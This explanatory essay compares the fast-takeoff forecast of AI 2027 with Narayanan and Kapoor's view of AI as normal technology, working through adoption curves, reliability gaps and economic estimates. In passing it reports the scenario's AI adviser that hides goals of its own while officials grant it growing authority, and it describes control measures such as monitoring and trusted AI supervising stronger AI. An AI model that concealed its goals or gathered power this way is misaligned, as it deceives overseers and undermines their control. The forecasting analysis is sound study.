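# Will AI spread slowly like earlier technologies, or automate organizations within a few years?

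## The two forecasts and the terms they use

Forecasters disagree about how long firms, hospitals and government departments would take to change the way they operate if artificial intelligence (AI) became able to do most office work. Those who expect it to take decades usually cite electricity and the internet, which both took a long time to reshape work. Both are general-purpose technologies, meaning technologies that people use across most of the economy and that prompt further innovations. Those who expect it to take a few years think AI may change work faster than these technologies did, because AI systems might themselves do some of the work that held earlier technologies back, starting with the research that improves AI.

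Two texts that appeared twelve days apart in April 2025 have come to stand for these answers.

### The two texts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the faster forecast, came out first, on April 3. It is a dated scenario of the coming years with two endings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it in a livelier style, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it. In the scenario, AI agents speed up and then take over AI research at one leading company. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. During 2027, the agents go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. The writers predict that superhuman AI's impact over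 the next decade will exceed the Industrial Revolution's.

Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* in November 2025 saying that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year, and that their medians, the years by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's own median when they began writing. At publication, the medians were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and Larsen. Later in 2025, they moved to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. The group also thought the climb in AI capabilities that the scenario describes within 2027 could plausibly run about five times slower or faster. An uneventful 2027 would therefore be only weak evidence against the scenario.

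Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, wrote the slower forecast. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, on April 15 in connection with its project on AI and democratic freedoms. By "normal," they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its transformative effects on the economy and society will take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean minor. They offer this forecast as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

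Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to write a dated scenario of their own. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they report that the *AI 2027* writers often ask them what 2027 will look like. They reply that it will look pretty much like 2025. When pressed about 2035 or 2045, they answer that such scenarios make sense only within the other side's way of thinking, and that people and institutions can still steer toward very different futures. This position is defensible, but it makes their forecast harder to test than *AI 2027*, which readers can check as its dates pass. Their forecast is mostly a claim about causes, so testing it means looking at why organizations change as slowly or as quickly as they do.

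### Strong AGI and recursive self-improvement

Much of the disagreement is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a kind of AI that does not yet exist. People use the term for very different levels of ability. Later in 2025, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor on a demanding definition in a joint statement published in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They define strong AGI as AI that learns, adapts, works autonomously and coordinates at least as well as top humans at virtually every task, and does so faster and more cheaply. Their shorthand is "humans in the cloud". An excellent chatbot would not qualify, nor would a coding agent that outperforms every programmer but cannot learn a new job.

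*AI 2027* predicts that recursive self-improvement will lead there. In this process, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. The paper expresses the speed-up as a multiplier on progress in algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into performance. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. If the computing power needed to train a given model halves every year with human research alone, a multiplier of 100 would halve it every 3.65 days, though perhaps only five to ten times before diminishing returns and physical limits stopped further reductions.

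Such a multiplier applies only to AI research, not to how long a hospital would then take to trust the result. Narayanan and Kapoor think even the research would be limited by factors outside the laboratory. They see strong AGI as a property of a system together with its environment, so they think developers could build it only through a long period of feedback from real use.

### From research paper to reorganized firm

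People often talk past one another about how fast AI is "spreading" because the word covers several different events. Narayanan and Kapoor take their terms from earlier research on how innovations diffuse. The example of a coding agent, from its origin to a bank's reorganization around it, illustrates each term.

*Invention* is the development of new methods that make AI more capable. Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, are one example. For the coding agent, the invention might be a published method for training a language model to write code, run it and correct its own mistakes. Researchers judge progress at this stage with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule.

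*Innovation* means building products and applications from those methods. For example, a company wraps the model in software that can open and edit a project's files, run the tests, and ask permission before deleting anything. Benchmark scores are much less informative at this stage. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan instead proposes uplift studies, which compare people who have the tool with people who do not.

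*Deployment* means making the capability available to users, whether or not they use it. The company can do this for millions of customers in an afternoon. Narayanan and Kapoor stress in their guide that deployment is not diffusion. They note that almost a year after OpenAI first released models in ChatGPT that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

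*Adoption* is the decision of a person, team or firm to use the technology. One programmer at the bank tries the agent on a tedious migration and keeps using it. Her team follows, and eventually the bank buys licences for everyone. Surveys can count these decisions, but a count of users does not measure the *intensity of use*, which is the share of the work people do with the technology. If 80 of the bank's 100 programmers use the agent for one hour of a 40-hour week, adoption is 80% and intensity is 2%. Narayanan's slides show a real gap of this kind, with 40% of American adults using generative AI but only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours involving it.

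*Diffusion* is the social process by which adoption spreads and deepens, including changes in organizations, norms and laws. At the bank, it begins in earnest when managers change who reviews code, how many junior programmers they hire and which projects are cheap enough to attempt. Regulators may have to decide who is responsible for a faulty payment system that no human wrote. Narayanan would look for this stage in economic indicators. He and Kapoor argue that every stage has its own speed limits. The *adoption lag* is the time between a technology becoming available and its wide productive use. The two forecasts differ most on how long this lag will be.

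### What agents can do in 2026

Both sides expect AI to keep improving, which makes their dispute harder to settle. In February 2026, the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than a hundred experts, found that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The agents still had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer tasks.

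By May 2026 the claims were much larger. Google said that a team of its agents had built a whole operating system for $916.92 in usage fees. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the claim with three co-authors in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They objected that the "single prompt" behind the project was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the agents' logs. Although Kapoor and Narayanan expect slow change, they and their co-authors accepted the run as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods, with little or no human help, without getting stuck or confused.

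The half-hour figure is compatible with the operating system because it describes dependable performance, while the operating system was a single success. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term *capability–reliability gap* for the difference between doing a task sometimes and doing it dependably. The gap matters most in *consequential tasks*, those in which an error can result in the loss of life, liberty or large sums of money, as in medicine, driving or criminal justice.

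None of this refutes the slower forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that they expect gradual effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. The *crux*, the question whose answer would change a person's position, is therefore what organizations will do with improved agents rather than whether agents will improve.

### The diffusion curve

When researchers plot the share of people or firms that use a technology against time, they often get a stretched S, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The standard formula for it is the logistic curve:

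share = K / (1 + e^(-r(t - t0)))

Here *share* is the fraction of firms, workers or working hours that use the technology at time *t*, in years. *K* is the ceiling, the share at which growth ends. The midpoint *t0* is the year when the share reaches half of *K*, *r* is the growth rate per year, and *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

The curve follows from assuming that growth is proportional both to the share already reached and to the fraction of the ceiling that remains. Growth is slow at first because there are few users for others to copy, and it slows again near the ceiling because few people are left to persuade. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter*, apply the same rule to networks of related technologies, but they let each ceiling rise as neighbouring technologies develop. That seems right for coding agents, since a bank could hand over more of its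 programming if either automated testing or the agents themselves improved.

The growth rate, r, determines how long the steep part of the curve lasts. The share reaches 10% of *K* when e^(-r(t - t0)) equals 9, which happens ln 9 / r years before the midpoint (ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 9 is about 2.2). It reaches 90% of *K* the same number of years after the midpoint, so the climb from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4 / r years. That is ten years if r = 0.44, about three if r = 1.5, and twenty if r = 0.22. The earlier climb from 1% to 10% of *K* takes another 2.4 / r years, during which casual observers may notice very little.

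It would be convenient if a few years of data told us which curve AI is on. They can give a rough value for *r*, because the bottom of the curve is close to plain exponential growth. They say almost nothing about *K*. Suppose that agents do 0.5% of office hours in some starting year and that *r* is 1. The formula then gives these shares for a low and a high ceiling:

| Years after start | Ceiling of 10% | Ceiling of 90% |
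|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 8.9% | 40.8% |
| 8 | 9.9% | 84.9% |

In the first two years, a survey with an error of one percentage point could not distinguish between the two columns. By the eighth year, agents do most office work in the second column but a tenth of it in the first, where any further increase depends on slower changes in how firms operate.

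*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that predictions from an S-curve become reliable once adoption has passed a third of its ceiling, the level where the curve flattens. It adds that the rule is trustworthy only when independent evidence has already established the ceiling, and nobody has that evidence for AI use in office work. The review *Forecasting* (2020) reports a stricter view, that no estimate of the ceiling is trustworthy before adoption reaches the curve's midpoint. It also warns that curve-fitting programs tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow, especially when the data are noisy. A fitted curve that shows AI use about to level off is therefore weaker evidence for the slower forecast than it looks.

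More survey data would not solve another problem, which is that the logistic formula keeps *r* constant, while in the faster forecast the pace changes. In the joint statement in Asterisk, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland agree that AI will spread fairly gradually until strong AGI is near, and they expect the pace to change around then. Several years of gradual adoption would therefore fit their forecast as well as Narayanan and Kapoor's. Telling the two forecasts apart before the change requires evidence about why organizations that already have access to capable agents still do so much of their work without them, and whether more capable agents would remove those reasons.

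## The case that AI will spread over decades

Narayanan and Kapoor think organizations change slowly because a better AI model removes only some of the obstacles to using AI in the workplace. It leaves users' habits, firms' procedures and the law unchanged.

### A speed limit at each stage

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Narayanan (2026) divides the path from invention to diffusion into four stages: methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster progress at one does little to speed up the others.

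In his World Bank slides, Narayanan says the limit on methods is herding, the tendency of researchers to crowd around the same ideas. He and Kapoor suspect that AI researchers may be worse than other scientific communities at finding new paradigms. This limit is probably the least important of the four for their argument, since they expect slow change even if methods improve quickly.

Products run into the capability–reliability gap, the difference between what an agent can do and what it can be relied on to do. Narayanan gives the example of an agent that scores 70% on a benchmark. A firm can hand it tasks if it always succeeds on the same 70%, but can hardly leave it alone with any task if it has a 30% chance of failing at each one. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these cases, so the team measured reliability separately. They tested whether agents perform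 consistently, handle small changes in their surroundings and detect their own failures, and whether people can undo the damage when agents fail. Across models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The result comes from only two benchmarks, but it would explain why firms with very capable agents still have people work alongside them.

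Early adoption depends on how fast people learn and on how safe the product is. Narayanan and Kapoor used to dismiss the feeling that AI is arriving faster than earlier technologies as a cognitive bias, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they say they were wrong. People who bought a computer and a dial-up connection in the 1990s had often practised at work or at a friend's house while they waited for prices to fall. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people must keep deciding whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They think it feels dramatically faster because people now have to decide to ignore AI, which most people do most of the time.

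Adaptation is the slowest stage, because firms have to reorganize their work, and legislatures, courts and professions have to change their rules. Narayanan expects this to take decades, as it did when factories switched to electricity, and he thinks it has hardly started even in software engineering. These changes often require many parties to act together. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from not modernizing it is plain. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example in their guide to argue that institutional reform is much less predictable than a change in users' habits. If they are right, some institutions might never adapt.

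AI has sometimes spread much faster than this. The deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun recalls that nearly every mobile speech-recognition system used a neural network within eighteen months of the first papers showing that deep learning improved the task. LeCun (2026) adds that within a few years, cars had automatic emergency braking that relied on similar networks. Methods can therefore become products quickly, but phone owners did not have to learn anything or reorganize their work when developers installed a better speech recognizer. The four-stage framework is consistent with such cases because it implies that AI will spread fastest where the fewest people have to change what they do.

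### Learning from use

The stages also feed back into one another. Developers learn from users what a product gets wrong and use this to build the next version, which attracts more users. In some fields, developers can run this loop inside a computer. *Lab vs. Life*, which analyzes the essay and which Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, contrasts self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that needed only three hours of games against itself to surpass every human chess player. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, but they had to do much of their learning on real roads, which took over two decades.

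Narayanan and Kapoor expect most valuable work to be more like driving than chess. Much of an organization's knowledge is tacit, meaning that its staff have never written it down. Firms protect other knowledge as trade secrets, and privacy rules restrict still more. Narayanan writes in his slides that learning from the internet is over and that AI now needs to learn by doing. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he says that systems can learn to handle unusual cases without programmers writing a rule for each one, but that they will often have to learn this inside real organizations.

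The harm that errors can cause then limits how quickly developers can expand each round of learning. Narayanan uses this to explain why AI tools that write research reports have been more useful than agents that shop online. An agent that buys the wrong thing costs its user money, while someone reading a report can ignore a bad paragraph.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a firm uses an agent to pay invoices and will accept losses of *L* dollars a month from its mistakes. If the agent makes a mistake on a fraction *p* of invoices, and each mistake costs *c* dollars to put right, the largest number of invoices the firm will give it is

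n = L / (p × c)

With *L* at $10,000, an error rate of 1% and a cost of $1,000 per mistake, the firm gives the agent 1,000 invoices a month. To give it 100,000, the firm would need an error rate of 0.01%. If real use halved the error rate every three months, reaching that rate would take about 20 months. If each halving took a year, it would take nearly seven years. But if a mistake cost only $10, the firm could give the agent 100,000 invoices a month from the start.

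A real feedback loop could speed up, because the firm would probably accept larger losses as its savings grew, and more use would give developers more data. Even the slower version of the example takes years rather than decades. For ordinary office work, the feedback loop is therefore not enough to justify Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, which also depends on firms reorganizing slowly.

The loop is much slower when AI has to discover something new about people or societies, because testing a drug or an economic policy means experimenting on people. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in *Lab vs. Life*, argue that societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers scale up such experiments rapidly. They describe the route to more general AI as a "ladder of generality" that people can climb only through slow and messy changes across society, according to a legal scholar's review in Jotwell,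 an online law journal.

Cotra mainly objects that AI might not need to learn each job by doing it. Training on games, code and other simulated work might make a system so good at learning that it could pick up an unfamiliar task from a few examples, as a capable new employee does. In the invoice example, such a system would start with a very low error rate, and the firm could skip most of the rounds. Narayanan accepts that this is possible in principle. He told Cotra that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would be evidence against a speed limit.

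### Limits outside the laboratory

The case for slow spread does not require AI capabilities to stop improving. Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, disappointed many users. In their guide, the two warned new readers that anyone persuaded by the release might have misunderstood the thesis. By their reasoning, neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is evidence about whether the thesis is right.

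They apply the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. An AI system might redesign itself many times, they argue, but a new design would not remove obstacles outside the system. Narayanan illustrates this with the hope that superintelligence will cure cancer. The hard part of developing a treatment is the clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of patients. If a drug needed five years of laboratory work and then twelve years of trials, an AI system that did the laboratory work in a day would shorten the total from seventeen years to about twelve.

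He also thinks people use "recursive self-improvement" for very different achievements. A company might mean that its model proposed many small changes to its own design, tested them automatically and kept the ones that worked. Engineers have long had tools for such searches. Or it might mean that AI had replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide whose ideas improve AI. Narayanan expects near-term self-improvement to help most with qualities that a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, and less with creativity, because nobody has a clear test for it. He therefore denies that self-improvement would lead almost automatically to humanlike AI, to AI that can do most paid work, or to superintelligence.

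In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if developers achieve recursive self-improvement. That is in tension with their statement that self-improvement is not a crux for them. If the external limits would hold however capable AI became, recursive self-improvement should barely affect their confidence. The footnote makes sense only if very capable AI might get around some of those limits.

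Clinical trials are an unusually favourable example for the argument that external limits will slow AI's spread. A trial takes years partly because researchers have to wait and see what happens in patients' bodies. A bank's approval process takes months because people have to read documents, check them, meet and decide. AI could conceivably do some of this, so the argument is weaker for that kind of delay.

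Narayanan and Kapoor have a further reason to expect small effects from large improvements, which is that AI is entering a world that people have already automated and regulated. Earlier software took over many of the steps that were easy to speed up. In the workflows they have studied, the steps that AI accelerates are seldom the ones that hold everything up, while regulation and other outside constraints protect the real bottlenecks. If a fraction *s* of a job's time goes on steps that AI can make *k* times faster, the job takes this share of its former time:

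(1 − s) + s / k

By Narayanan's rough estimate, coding and debugging made up a third of software engineers' work. Even if AI did that third instantly, the whole job would take two-thirds as long, so engineers would work at most 1.5 times as fast. A model a hundred times better at coding would not raise that limit, but one that could also gather requirements and test the finished product would.

A faster workflow may not benefit society either. Narayanan and Kapoor think rivals in highly competitive fields, such as law and scientific research, often use the time they save to outdo one another. If AI helps both sides of a lawsuit write longer filings, both may have more to read and the judge may decide no sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor study particular industries, so their statement that they find such patterns "repeatedly" is useful testimony, but they have not published a count of how often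 AI does and does not speed up a bottleneck.

### Human work as the control of AI

Narayanan and Kapoor do expect most jobs to change greatly eventually. They predict that people will spend more and more of their working time specifying what AI should do and making sure it does it. Narayanan compares future knowledge workers to crane operators, who control machines that do the lifting. He thinks a shift to jobs that consist mostly of supervising AI would have a precedent in the Industrial Revolution, which redefined work almost as completely.

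*Lab vs. Life* lists several methods of control from the essay that go beyond having a person watch a screen, including testing systems before release, monitoring them in use and giving each system only the abilities its job requires. Engineers can also add circuit breakers, which stop a system when it goes outside set limits, and use simpler, more trusted AI systems to supervise more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to drive most of the adoption of these controls, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. They want regulation to strengthen that incentive.

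They admit that firms will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from end to end, because specifying and checking the work takes up people's time. But they think the safety risks of doing so will hold firms back. Those risks deter a firm most when it pays for its own mistakes, as a crane owner does if the crane drops a load on the owner's building. The deterrent is weaker when customers or the public bear the losses, or when the harm appears years later.

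Cotra asked Narayanan about a world in which people are chief executives only on paper and have to let AI make every decision because their competitors do. He replied that he thought we were "definitely headed for that world", and compared it to the way no company today could compete without internet access. He expects the change to take decades, and he thinks it is too early to reason about companies that AI runs entirely. His answer is consistent with slow diffusion, but it is harder to reconcile with a future in which people remain in control, since executives who can't overrule the AI without falling behind their competitors have very little control.

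They would probably reply that people still have a choice. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay presents "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Their guide calls the view "as much a prescription as a prediction". Because they reject the idea that technology determines its own future, they do not think anyone can forecast how AI will be controlled without asking what people will decide. *Lab vs. Life* summarizes their position as a prediction that there is no fast path to AI general enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and a choice to keep people and safety measures in place even when it is tempting to do without them.

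Combining prediction with advice makes the view more useful for guiding policy, but harder to test. Suppose many firms stopped supervising their AI agents in 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor could say the firms had ignored good advice, while a critic could say the prediction had failed, and both would have a point. To test the view fairly, it helps to separate the claim that people *can* keep control of AI from the claim that most of them *will*.

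### Economists' modest estimates

Some economists reach modest forecasts without using the four stages. They multiply the share of work that AI affects by the amount it saves on that work. *Lab vs. Life* reports an early example, in which Americans used generative AI in 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours in August 2024, and this translated into a labour productivity increase of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of the range imply that people were about 25% more productive in the hours when they used AI.

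The same year, the economist Daron Acemoglu did a similar calculation for the tasks he thought firms could profitably hand to AI. He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by no more than about 0.7% over ten years. Both figures date from before agents could do much, so the method behind them is now more useful than the forecasts.

Under this method, even wide adoption need not produce explosive growth. If people used AI in 40% of their working hours and were still 25% more productive in those hours, the total gain would be 10%. That would add about one percentage point a year to growth if spread over ten years, or about half a point if spread over twenty. The result depends heavily on the 25% figure, which applies to people working with an AI assistant. If AI did whole jobs on its own, the saving on each job would be far larger,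 so these estimates support the slower forecast only as long as AI works mainly as an aid.

More recent statements from economists are cautious but give fewer numbers. An article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine (IMF, 2025) argues that economics and history should make people wary of extreme predictions in either direction, and finds that railways and steam power inspired equally strong hopes and fears. Krugman (2026) says in *The Economics of Technological Change* that it is still difficult to predict what AI will do and that he has no special insight into it. He has also pointed out that the productivity boom from information technology in the 1990s and 2000s faded disappointingly early, which suggests that a technology can spread widely and still add less to growth than people hoped. Diane Coyle noted in Project Syndicate's *Will the AI Revolution Lead to Greater Prosperity?*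 (2024) that technological advances rarely raise living standards at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less cautious than some others in this group. They think their expectations for AI's effect on labour are among the more aggressive held by economists who study the subject, and Narayanan compares the eventual transformation to the Industrial Revolution.

### What "normal" rules out

Many readers of the original essay found its thesis almost too obvious to argue about. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that it is "a very weak claim". They say its core is the causal framework behind the four stages and doesn't include any specific impact. They spell it out because many people in AI hold an incompatible belief, that sufficiently intelligent AI would remove these obstacles. They point out that two opposing worldviews can each seem self-evident to the people who hold them.

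The four-stage framework does not show that AI will take decades to spread. Someone could accept all four stages and expect AI to pass through them in five years. How long each stage lasts is a separate empirical question that needs its own evidence.

The word "normal" is vague. A contributor to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the word brings to mind smartphones and recommendation algorithms, whereas Narayanan seems to imagine a gradual path to AI that could run a whole company.

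Narayanan weakens the thesis further in his keynote, where he calls the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, perhaps through recursive self-improvement. *AI 2027* predicts such a discontinuity, so with this qualification the two forecasts barely conflict. But Narayanan also makes the bolder claim that no milestone a company might reach in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, which does contradict *AI 2027*.

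Some of the essay's narrower predictions could fail sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The persuasion prediction covers only acts against self-interest, so an AI system could win debates or raise more money for charity without refuting it. Both predictions bear more directly on their doubts about superintelligence than on the speed of adoption, since AI could be mediocre at forecasting elections and still take over most bookkeeping.

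Narayanan gave more relevant tests in his conversation with Cotra. She asked about an agent that could shop or plan a wedding as reliably as people need it to, but was too slow and expensive to sell. He said this would be "super convincing", because he does not expect cost to remain a barrier for long. She then asked him to imagine finding that the AI companies had rapidly given AI systems internal authority over whole teams, purchasing decisions and large sums of money. He said that would be really strong evidence and would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed.

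## The case that AI agents will transform organizations within a few years

*AI 2027*, a story by Kokotajlo and his co-writers, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that gives AI systems even more authority than in the case Narayanan said would change his views. OpenBrain, the story's leading American AI company, uses its best agents for its own research before selling them.

### From coding to AI research

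In the AI 2027 scenario, coding is automated first because AI companies have plenty of their own code to train on, and a computer can check whether a program works. In early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster with its AI agents than they would with human researchers alone. AI 2027 compares the model behind these agents to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". By January 2027 its successor triples the pace, and every researcher in effect manages a team of AIs. In March the company has a system that codes better, faster and more cheaply than its best engineer. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which AI 2027 treats as equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed.

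Even so, algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. Extra coding labour brings diminishing returns, experiments need scarce computing power, and the agents still lack "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. OpenBrain tries to train this ability by having a thousand copies work together on research problems and scoring the results. By August its AI is better than people at all the intellectual work in AI research, and by December it is far better than the best humans at every intellectual task.

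The coding step has the best evidence. METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, found that the length of the coding tasks agents could handle doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months from 2024 on. AI 2027 projected that if the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 agents would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person years. It then allowed for the gap between METR's tasks and real work.

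They had less evidence for the research step. They estimated how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next, then shortened that time to reflect how much they thought AI would speed up the work. The weak point is research taste, which they describe as hard to train because feedback takes longer and data are scarcer than in coding. This is close to Narayanan's objection that nobody has a clear test for creativity. They also say their forecast is substantially better grounded up to 2026 than after that.

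A rough calculation shows how much of the scenario depends on this step. Suppose the multiplier on algorithmic progress stays constant until the writers give a new one. OpenBrain then makes the following progress in 2027, measured in the time that human researchers would have needed for it:

| Months of 2027 | Multiplier | Progress made |
|---|---|---|
| March to May | 4 | 12 months |
| June and July | 10 | 20 months |
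| August | 25 | 25 months |
| September | 50 | 50 months |

That is nearly nine years of progress in seven months, almost half of it in September. OpenBrain would have needed more than two years to make the same progress if the multiplier had stayed at 4, and almost six years at 1.5.

New chips would shorten those times somewhat. The writers attribute about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power, which the agents do not speed up. If the two halves simply add, a multiplier of *m* makes AI as a whole progress this many times faster:

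(m + 1) / 2

At a multiplier of 10 that comes to 5.5, close to the writers' own figure of about five.

### From the laboratory to the economy

In July 2027 of the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain releases a cheaper version of its AI that is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. By October, AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024. Unemployment has risen by only about one percentage point, and AI has also created some new jobs. The scenario assumes that firms can hand over whole jobs within months of getting a good enough system. AI 2027 suggests that firms get help with this, since it describes that summer as the best time ever to be a consultant who integrates AI into businesses. If those consultants are people, their number limits how many firms can change at once.

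The story then splits into two endings. In the one where OpenBrain keeps racing against China, cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress spend hours a day talking to the company's newest model by the end of 2027. Those who refuse lose out to rivals who use it. The writers think the story would work even if the model had only the political skill of a typical corporate lobbyist, because officials already want to beat China. But they assume that officials will keep giving a useful adviser more authority and will fail to notice that this one has goals of its own.

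In the AI 2027 scenario, factories change last. In 2028 both countries set up special economic zones, where officials waive regulations and AI directs the construction. Human workers follow its instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The scenario bases this pace on the conversion of industry in the Second World War and assumes that superintelligent management would make it about five times faster. It also estimates that a robot economy might double in about a year, compared with about twenty years for today's economy, because a modern car factory, by its calculation, produces its own weight in cars in less than a year.

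The comparison with a car factory is generous, because a car factory cannot build another car factory and buys its steel, chips and machine tools from suppliers. The writers partly answer this objection by letting the robots trade with the human economy at first, but the robots would eventually have to do the suppliers' work. Kokotajlo expects governments to try to build such an economy anyway. In the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez's summary of his view, whoever succeeds first would gain unheard-of economic and military advantages.

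The writers partly keep one of Narayanan's external limits. Even with superintelligence, new medicines pass through the US Food and Drug Administration at a speed they call unprecedented but "still excruciatingly slow".

Lifland told AXRP that the writers had to trade likelihood against detail, since vague predictions are easier to get right. It is easy to underestimate how much detail lowers the likelihood. If each of the five steps (coding, research, workers, advisers and factories) had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 17%. The chance of the first three, which would be enough to transform many offices, would be about 34%.

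Kokotajlo wrote a rougher scenario in 2021, and he and Lifland note in the footnotes to *AI 2027* that it correctly anticipated the rise of chatbots and training runs costing $100 million. That is a good reason to take the early steps in *AI 2027* seriously, but a weaker reason to trust the later ones, which depend on how everyone else responds to what AI companies build.

### AI as a new colleague

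Alexander replied to Narayanan and Kapoor on behalf of the AI Futures Project in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He says the biggest disagreement is over recursive self-improvement, which he expects to begin within two to ten years and to remove most of the obstacles they describe. He also argues that they are wrong about how today's AI spreads.

Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to hospital software for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One widely sold tool looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Alexander thinks such tools are a relic of the 2010s. To adopt one, a hospital's medical director had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, hire specialists to connect it to the hospital's systems and train doctors to use it. A doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion just types in a treatment plan and asks whether it raises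 any red flags. Alexander, a doctor, does this regularly. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says the figure feels right to him.

He thinks this is because AI is general and humanlike enough to enter a workflow as a colleague would. A lawyer already knows how to consult a paralegal, and a politician knows how to consult a staffer, so neither has to learn a new kind of tool. They also don't have to wait for their employer to install one, and many employees use AI against company policy.

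This is a good answer to the claim that early adoption must be slow, but it applies less to adaptation, the stage that Narayanan and Kapoor think takes decades. A doctor who asks an AI for a second opinion still sees the same patients in the same appointments, and the hospital employs as many people as before. The comparison with a colleague is also limited, because an employee can ask an AI for advice without telling anyone, but someone in authority usually has to approve an agent's actions. Before an agent can change a patient's record or pay an invoice, that person has to give it access and take responsibility for its mistakes. So the easy route to adoption that Alexander describes may be mostly closed to agents.

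He also objects to measuring AI's importance by hours of use. On the day the group released *AI 2027*, reporters noticed that new American tariff rates matched a formula that several chatbots suggested when asked. The government denied using AI. If a staffer had used it, one session would have affected world trade while adding almost nothing to the hours. This is a fair criticism of using hours to measure influence, but it doesn't support the claim that AI is about to take over office work, because hours of use would have to rise if it did.

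Alexander's other main point is that Narayanan and Kapoor look at cautious institutions, while the most aggressive adopters set the pace. Three matter most in the scenario:

- AI laboratories, which face little regulation and know how to use their own models
- government, especially politicians and their staff
- the military, which Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left out of their analysis because much of its work is classified

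He grants that some organizations will hold out as long as they can, and that robots and factories present more barriers than offices do. But he thinks this matters little if the three key adopters move first. Laboratories could use AI to build superintelligence, then use it to persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape.

The laboratories are the most convincing of the three examples, since the people who build a model can start using it at once. The military example is weaker because a contract shows only a decision to buy. Alexander notes that the US Defense Department signed $800 million of contracts with four AI companies in 2025, more than a year before OpenBrain's first such contract in *AI 2027*. In *AI 2027* itself, bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the department's use of OpenBrain's models.

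### The teenage driver

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of slow learning is the two decades of self-driving car development. Alexander replies that teenagers learn to drive within months despite practising irregularly, and that some drive acceptably after 10 to 20 hours at the wheel. Teenagers and self-driving cars use the same roads, so he thinks the difference probably lies in *data efficiency*, meaning how much a learner gains from each example.

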